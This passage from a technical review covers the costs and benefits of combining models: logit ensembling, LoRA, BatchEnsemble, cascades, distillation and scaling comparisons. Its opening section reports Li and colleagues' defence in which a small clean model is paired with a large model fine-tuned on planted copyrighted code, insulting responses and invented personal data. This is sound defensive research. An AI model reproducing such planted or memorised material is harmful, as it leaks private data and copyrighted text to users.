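A small model may be more useful against faults that come from particular training data, because its developers can avoid training it on those data. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Purifying Large Language Models by Ensembling a Small Language Model*, propose pairing an untrusted large model with a small one trained on a carefully checked dataset. Their method averages the two models' logits for each *token* (a word or part of a word).

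Suppose the large model has memorised a passage and gives each next token a probability of 90%, while the small model gives it 5%. If there is only one other possible token, averaging the two models' logits with equal weight gives the memorised token a probability of 41%. The large model alone would reproduce eight tokens in a row 43% of the time, but the combined model would do so less than 0.1% of the time.

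Li and colleagues fine-tuned large models on material they had planted. Instead of training a small model on checked data, they paired these with small public pre-trained models that had not been trained on that material. The planted material was 300 pieces of code standing in for copyrighted work, 300 questions or phrases with mildly insulting responses, and 400 items of invented personal data. For the code and the insulting responses, the table gives the number of outputs that repeat at least eight planted tokens in a row. For the personal data, it gives the number of leaked items. The ordinary tests are coding problems, with ten attempts at each, and science questions.

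| Planted material | Large and small models | Large model's share | Reduction in repeated or leaked material | Ordinary test: large alone | Pair | Small alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | CodeLlama 13B and 7B | 60% | 87% | 49.3% | 48.5% | 45.7% |
| Insulting responses | Llama 2 13B and 7B | 40% | 87% | 92.7% | 91.6% | 91.0% |
| Personal data | Pythia 2.8B and 160M | 20% | 85% | 84.2% | 72.7% | 66.3% |

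The first two pairs lost little accuracy on these tests, but their small models were more than half the size of the large ones and nearly as accurate. The second pair's score fell from 40.3% to 35.2% on a harder reasoning test. The Pythia pair, whose small model was much smaller, lost 11.5 points on the science questions. Giving its large model 60% of the weight preserved more accuracy but reduced leaks by only 20%.

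In another experiment, Li and colleagues used the large Llama 2 model for the first two tokens of a response and the small one for the rest. This nearly eliminated long runs of the insulting responses and matched the large model's accuracy on ordinary tests. But one of those tests asks only for the last word of a passage, so the large model may have supplied most or all of the answer. The result doesn't show that longer responses would be as good as the large model's.

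The small models gave protection because they had never seen the planted material. Public models of different sizes often learn from similar web pages, so both models in a pair could have memorised the same text. Training the small model from scratch on thoroughly checked data would avoid this. Li and colleagues did not test the pairs against an attacker who knew about the small model and adapted the planted material or the prompts to it.

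## What does a combination cost, and how can the cost be cut?

Combining models can increase training compute, the memory needed to hold the models, the compute for each prediction, and the delay before the answer arrives. Reducing one of these doesn't necessarily reduce the others. For example, two models on separate machines can answer about as quickly as one, but they use twice the memory and compute. The increase can also be far out of proportion to the benefit, as with the stacked tabular models described earlier, which took 253 times the compute of the best single model.

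### How much does a small model add?

Roh and colleagues counted the parameters and arithmetic operations that LEVI and competing methods need. The table gives their figures for T5x, with M for million and G for billion. They did not include the soup or the distilled pair, so the table applies the same counts to those methods. Distillation trains one new model to imitate an ensemble.

| Option | Parameters trained | Parameters in memory | Operations per prediction | Delay |
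|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fine-tuned T5x | 60M | 60M | 33G | One model |
| Average of two fine-tuned T5x models | 120M | 120M | 66G | One model in parallel, two in sequence |
| LEVI with a frozen T5x | 2M | 62M | 33G + 4M | Slightly over one model |
| LEVI with a fine-tuned T5x | 62M | 62M | 33G + 4M | Slightly over one model |
| Soup of five fine-tuned T5x models | 300M | 60M | 33G | One model |
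| Two fine-tuned T5x models distilled into a third | 180M | 60M | 33G | One model |

LEVI adds about 3% to the memory and 0.01% to the compute per prediction. The compute estimate uses a figure of 33G operations from an earlier study of T5x. A short film record may need fewer operations, but even with a tenth as many, LEVI would add only about 0.1% to the compute.

The small network needs so little compute because it looks up only one user's numbers and one film's numbers at a time, but it still has to store the numbers for every user and film. A shop with 100 million customers and 64 numbers for each would need 6.4 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as T5x has.

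The added compute is less negligible for images. With ViT, LEVI adds about 15M parameters to 86M and about 5G operations to 17.5G, which is roughly 29% more compute. The small model is a convolutional network, which performs far more operations than it has parameters because it applies each weight at many positions in the image. It still adds much less compute than a second ViT, which would add 100%. Whether a partner counts as small therefore depends on its design and on the size of the model it joins.

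### Saving on training

Each training step has a forward pass, which makes a prediction, and a backward pass, which computes how to change the weights. The backward pass typically takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass. Freezing the large model removes its backward pass, and so saves about two-thirds of the compute spent on that model. If the training inputs don't change, one can also store the frozen model's outputs after the first pass through the data and reuse them.

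Freezing also saves memory. Roh and colleagues trained T5x with Adam, a standard method that stores two running averages for every trained parameter, in addition to the latest gradient. Training 62M parameters therefore requires storing about 186M extra numbers, while training 2M requires about 6M. Several tasks can also share one frozen model. Ten fine-tuned copies of T5x have 600M parameters, but one frozen T5x with ten sets of LEVI's additional layers would have about 80M. The frozen version took the fewest resources to train and was also the most accurate on both Amazon shifts.

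LoRA is a compromise between freezing and full fine-tuning. It leaves a weight matrix unchanged and learns a correction to it, which is the product of two narrow matrices. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, a correction of rank 8 has 16,000 parameters instead of a million. This saves a lot of memory but less compute, because the backward pass still has to go through the large model. LoRA may also reduce accuracy, since LEVI did worse on the three ImageNet collections with a LoRA-tuned ViT than with a half-tuned one.

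Another way to save is to let the members of an ensemble share most of their training, but this makes them more alike. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, trained small language models that shared the first part of their training and then continued separately. They measured how much averaging the models lowered the loss, compared with averaging fully independent models. If the models share a fraction f of their training, the share of this benefit that they lose is about

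0.857 × f^0.445.

Pairs of models that share a tenth of their training lose about 31% of the benefit of being combined, and pairs that share half lose 63%. Pairs that differed only in their LoRA corrections did worse still, disagreeing a quarter to a half as much as pairs that branched at the same point and trained all their weights. A small model trained from scratch avoids this problem because it shares no training with the large model, and it takes little compute to train.

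*BatchEnsemble* saves memory by sharing weights. Wen, Tran and Ba (2020), in *BatchEnsemble*, gave each member of an ensemble two short lists of numbers, r and s, for every layer. The member's weight in row i and column j is

shared weight × rᵢ × sⱼ.

A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million shared weights, and each member adds only 2,000 of its own. In one network, four members needed 10% more parameters than a single model, whereas four separate networks would need 300% more. Each member still has to process every input, so most of the arithmetic remains. But a chip can process the members together, which makes the method faster. Wen and colleagues report a threefold speedup for four members.

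Its members may be too similar to be worth averaging, however. Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, compared it with a single network and an ordinary ensemble:

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 with heavy artificial damage |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 94.1% | 55.8% |
| BatchEnsemble | 93.8% | 54.7% |
| Ordinary ensemble | 95.2% | 57.5% |

In another test on handwritten digits, the BatchEnsemble members made nearly identical predictions. Wen and colleagues had reported better results, but with larger networks and much longer training. BatchEnsemble also can't pair a pre-trained model with one trained from scratch, because its members share their main weights. Roh and colleagues suggest using BatchEnsemble for LEVI's adapting layers, but this would save little with T5x because LEVI adds only 2M parameters in total.

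### Running the large model only when needed

A *cascade* runs a cheap model first and uses a more expensive one only if the cheap model is not confident enough. If the cheap model costs c, the large one costs C, and the cascade passes on a fraction q of inputs, the average cost per prediction is

c + qC.

This is less than the cost of the large model alone if q is below 1 − c/C.

Wang, Kondratyuk and colleagues (2020), in *Wisdom of Committees*, built cascades from EfficientNets, a family of image classifiers numbered from B0 (the smallest) to B7. B0 needs 0.39 billion operations and B1 needs 0.69 billion. Their cascade passed 21.3% of ImageNet images on to B1, so its average cost was

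0.39 + 0.213 × 0.69 = 0.54 billion operations.

The cascade used 22% less compute than B1 alone and was slightly more accurate, at 79.3% against 79.1%. Running both models on every image would take 1.08 billion operations per image. The cascade uses less compute than B1 alone as long as it sends fewer than about 43% of images to B1.

The savings were larger for more accurate models. In one cascade of a B3 and three separately trained B5s, about two-thirds of images needed only the B3, and 5.5% needed all four networks. The table compares this cascade with B7 and with an ordinary ensemble of two B5s. The cascade's worst-case operations and training time are sums of its members' figures.

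| Model | Accuracy | Average operations | Worst-case operations | Average delay | Training (TPU days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B7 | 84.1% | 37G | 37G | 126.6 ms | 160 |
| Two B5s, averaged | 84.1% | 20.5G | 20.5G | Not reported | 96 |
| Cascade of B3 and three B5s | 84.2% | 6.9G | 32.7G | 23.2 ms | 168 |

The cascade was more than five times as fast as B7, but it took slightly more compute to train and has to keep four networks in memory. A cascade can also be fast on average but slow on the hardest images. Another cascade, designed to match B6, used up to 25.9 billion operations on such images, compared with 19.1 billion for B6. Wang and colleagues could limit the worst case to 15 billion by choosing different networks, with almost no increase in the average.

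These tests used familiar ImageNet data and models trained on the same images, so they show that cascades save compute but not that they are robust to new data. The cascades also needed several good classifiers. A small network trained from scratch may be confident and correct on too few inputs to save much compute.

### Why cascades are risky on new data

When an input reaches the second model, Wang and colleagues average the outputs of all the models run so far. But inputs that stop at the first model get no benefit from averaging. Suppose a small model is confident on 80 of 100 images and gets 76 of those right. Averaging its outputs with a large model's might correct three of its four errors and introduce one new error, for a net gain of two images. The cascade gives up that gain but runs the large model on only 20 images, which may be a reasonable trade.

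A cascade could lose much more accuracy on new data. If the small model remains confident on 80 images but is right on only 50 of them, the cascade keeps all 30 errors, however good the large model is. If the two models' outputs were averaged instead, the large model would at least affect the answer. This matters when the from-scratch model has learned a shortcut, because it may be most confident on the images where the shortcut misleads it.

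*Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations* (2026) describes two ways that a shift in the data can harm a cascade. The small model may be too confident and accept inputs that it should pass on, or it may become less confident and pass on so many that the cascade no longer reduces computation. If the B0 and B1 cascade passed on 60% of images instead of 21.3%, it would need 0.80 billion operations per image, more than B1 alone.

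Some small models' confidence scores are almost useless for detecting errors, even before the data shifts. *The Illusion of Certainty* (2026) describes a distilled language model with 0.6 billion parameters that reported 100% confidence but failed nearly half the time, so no confidence threshold could separate its right answers from its wrong ones. A different training method produced a model with about 58% accuracy and an average confidence of about 30%. This model is safer for a cascade, but it is underconfident and might send more questions to the larger model than necessary. The paper did not test either model in a cascade.

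Better signals for when to use the large model can reduce the computation a cascade needs. *Bi-directional Model Cascading with Proxy Confidence* (2025) used the small model's internal activity and a prediction of the large model's confidence, which reduced the number of inputs passed on by up to 42.5% compared with using the small model's top probability. *Gatekeeper* (2025) instead trained the small model to be confident only when it was right, which can reduce its accuracy across all inputs. Both methods learn from available data, so their signals could become unreliable if the data shifts.

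For film ratings, a fixed rule might be safer than relying on confidence. The system could always use the large model for films missing from the training data, as with the weighting rule suggested earlier. This would cover new films, but not films in the training data whose ratings had since changed.

### Distilling an ensemble into one model

*Distillation* trains a student model to match the predictions of a teacher, which can be a single model or an ensemble. If an ensemble gives a photograph a 70% probability of being a dog, 25% of being a wolf and 5% of being a cat, the student learns to give similar probabilities instead of only the label "dog". Training takes more compute because it includes training the ensemble, but running the student takes no more than running any other model of its size.

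In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) distilled an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter language models into a single 300-million-parameter model. They trained this student model on a mix of real text and text generated by the ensemble. The table shows the loss on held-out text (lower is better).

| Model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Best single model without distillation | 3.57 |
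| Student of one model | About 3.43 |
| Student of the eight-model ensemble | 3.36 |
| Eight-model ensemble | 3.32 |

The ensemble's student kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. But a student distilled from a single model of the same size and design lowered the loss about two-thirds of the way from 3.57 to 3.36, so much of the gain came from distillation itself rather than from having eight teachers. The held-out text also came from the same source as the training text, so the losses don't show whether the gain would hold under a distribution shift.

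There is a general reason to doubt that it would. In the earlier two-feature example, averaging the logits of the from-scratch and pre-trained models gives a single model with weights of (1, 1.10). For the input (−1, 1), this model gives label 1 a probability of 52%. A student trained to match the average on the task's data learns nothing about the first feature's weight, because that feature is always zero in the data. If the student's weights start at zero, it gives label 1 a probability of 75% on the same input, like the from-scratch model. If they start at the pre-trained values, it gives 29%, like the pre-trained model. Either way, the student matches the ensemble perfectly on familiar data but loses the effect of averaging on new data.

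Deep networks don't follow this linear example exactly, but experiments show a similar pattern. *Efficient Evaluation-Time Uncertainty Estimation by Improved Distillation* (2019) found that a student's uncertainty matched the ensemble's on familiar images but was much less reliable on unfamiliar ones. Having the teacher label cropped and mirrored images separately, instead of reusing its label for the original, improved the results.

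Kannangara and Dutta (2026), in *Do Student LLMs Inherit OOD Robustness?*, distilled single language models rather than ensembles. The students fell further behind their teachers on new data than on familiar data. One student scored 82.0% on the familiar data (MNLI) but only 52.3% on the new data (HANS), where guessing would give 50%. Training it on paraphrases as well raised its HANS score to 61.0%. Giving more weight to examples where the teacher's answers were consistent across all paraphrases raised the score only to 61.5%, and that 0.5-point difference is smaller than the variation between runs.

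On another task, finding answers in a passage, paraphrasing raised the same kind of student's score on one set of new questions from 28.2 to 51.9, but lowered its score on familiar questions from 70.6 to 51.5. Still, the results on both tasks suggest that a student needs to be trained on its teacher's answers to a wide range of inputs. These inputs don't need human labels, because the teacher supplies the answers.

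A student also loses information about disagreement if it learns only the ensemble's average. Two models that each give a class 50% have the same average as a pair that gives it 100% and 0%. In *Ensemble Distribution Distillation*, Malinin (2019) trained the student to reproduce the spread of the members' predictions as well, and this student detected unfamiliar inputs better than an ordinary one. *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets* (2021) extended this approach to larger tasks. Its students nearly matched the ensembles at detecting unfamiliar images on most datasets, though a student that detects an unfamiliar image may still misclassify it.

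For tabular data, a student can be a set of boosted trees. *Pocket Foundation Models* (Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues, 2026) distilled the pre-trained model TabICLv2 into trees and tested them on 153 datasets. It measured the *AUC*, which for two classes is the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| Model | AUC | Delay |
|---|---|---|
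| TabICLv2, on a GPU | 0.908 | 151 ms |
| Trees distilled from TabICLv2, on a CPU | 0.882 | 1.9 ms |
| Same type of trees, trained only on labels | 0.872 | Not reported |

The distilled trees kept 96.5% of the teacher's AUC, but trees trained only on labels already came close to that. Distillation closed little more than a quarter of the gap between those label-only trees and TabICLv2. Averaging several teachers' predictions before distilling added less than 0.001. The researchers did not test the distilled trees on shifted data, so it is unclear whether the trees would keep any robustness their teachers had.

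### Would one larger model do as well?

The compute used for a second model could instead go towards making the first one larger. Abe and colleagues found that a larger image classifier did about as well as an ensemble of similar ones, and theory gives this some support. *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* (2024) studies simple models that only learn weights for a fixed set of random features. If the total number of features is fixed and the training settings are ideal, one model with all the features is never worse on average than several models that divide them up. *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (2024) finds that the difference between one large model and an ensemble becomes negligible when the models are large enough, whatever the test data. But these results are for ensembles whose members differ only at random, not for models trained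 on different data.

Real networks learn their own features, and some do better as ensembles. The two EfficientNet-B5s in the earlier table matched B7 with 45% less compute. Kim and colleagues found a similar advantage when text was scarce and they trained models repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens. As a single model grew, its estimated loss approached a limit of 3.43. An ensemble of three 300-million-parameter models had a lower loss than that, and the estimated limit as they added more members was 3.34. Ensembles of models half that size didn't beat the single model's limit.

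When training text is more plentiful, a single larger model usually does better than an ensemble. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared ensembles of two or three language models with single models that had the same total number of parameters or the same training compute. Most of the ensembles had higher loss, but the gap generally shrank as the models grew. On specialised data such as chess games, chemical formulas and computer-checked proofs, some ensembles overtook the single model.

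The trend arises because the benefit of averaging shrinks more slowly with size than the benefit of enlarging a model. In one family of models, a tenfold increase in size reduces the benefit of averaging by about 31% and the benefit of enlarging by about 44%. If averaging gave half as much benefit as enlarging at some size, the two would become equal only after about a 2,000-fold increase. Extrapolating this far is very uncertain, but it suggests that a trend in favour of ensembles may not matter at practical sizes.

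All these comparisons involve members of similar size. When a large model is combined with a small one, a single model using the same total compute would be only slightly larger than the original. LEVI with T5x uses as much compute as a T5x with 3% more parameters. If the avoidable part of the loss shrank with size as it did in Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' language models, the larger T5x would reduce it by less than 1%, so extra size probably doesn't explain LEVI's gains on ratings. Extra size could more plausibly explain some of the gain on images, where LEVI uses as much compute as a ViT about 29% larger, which Roh and colleagues did not test.
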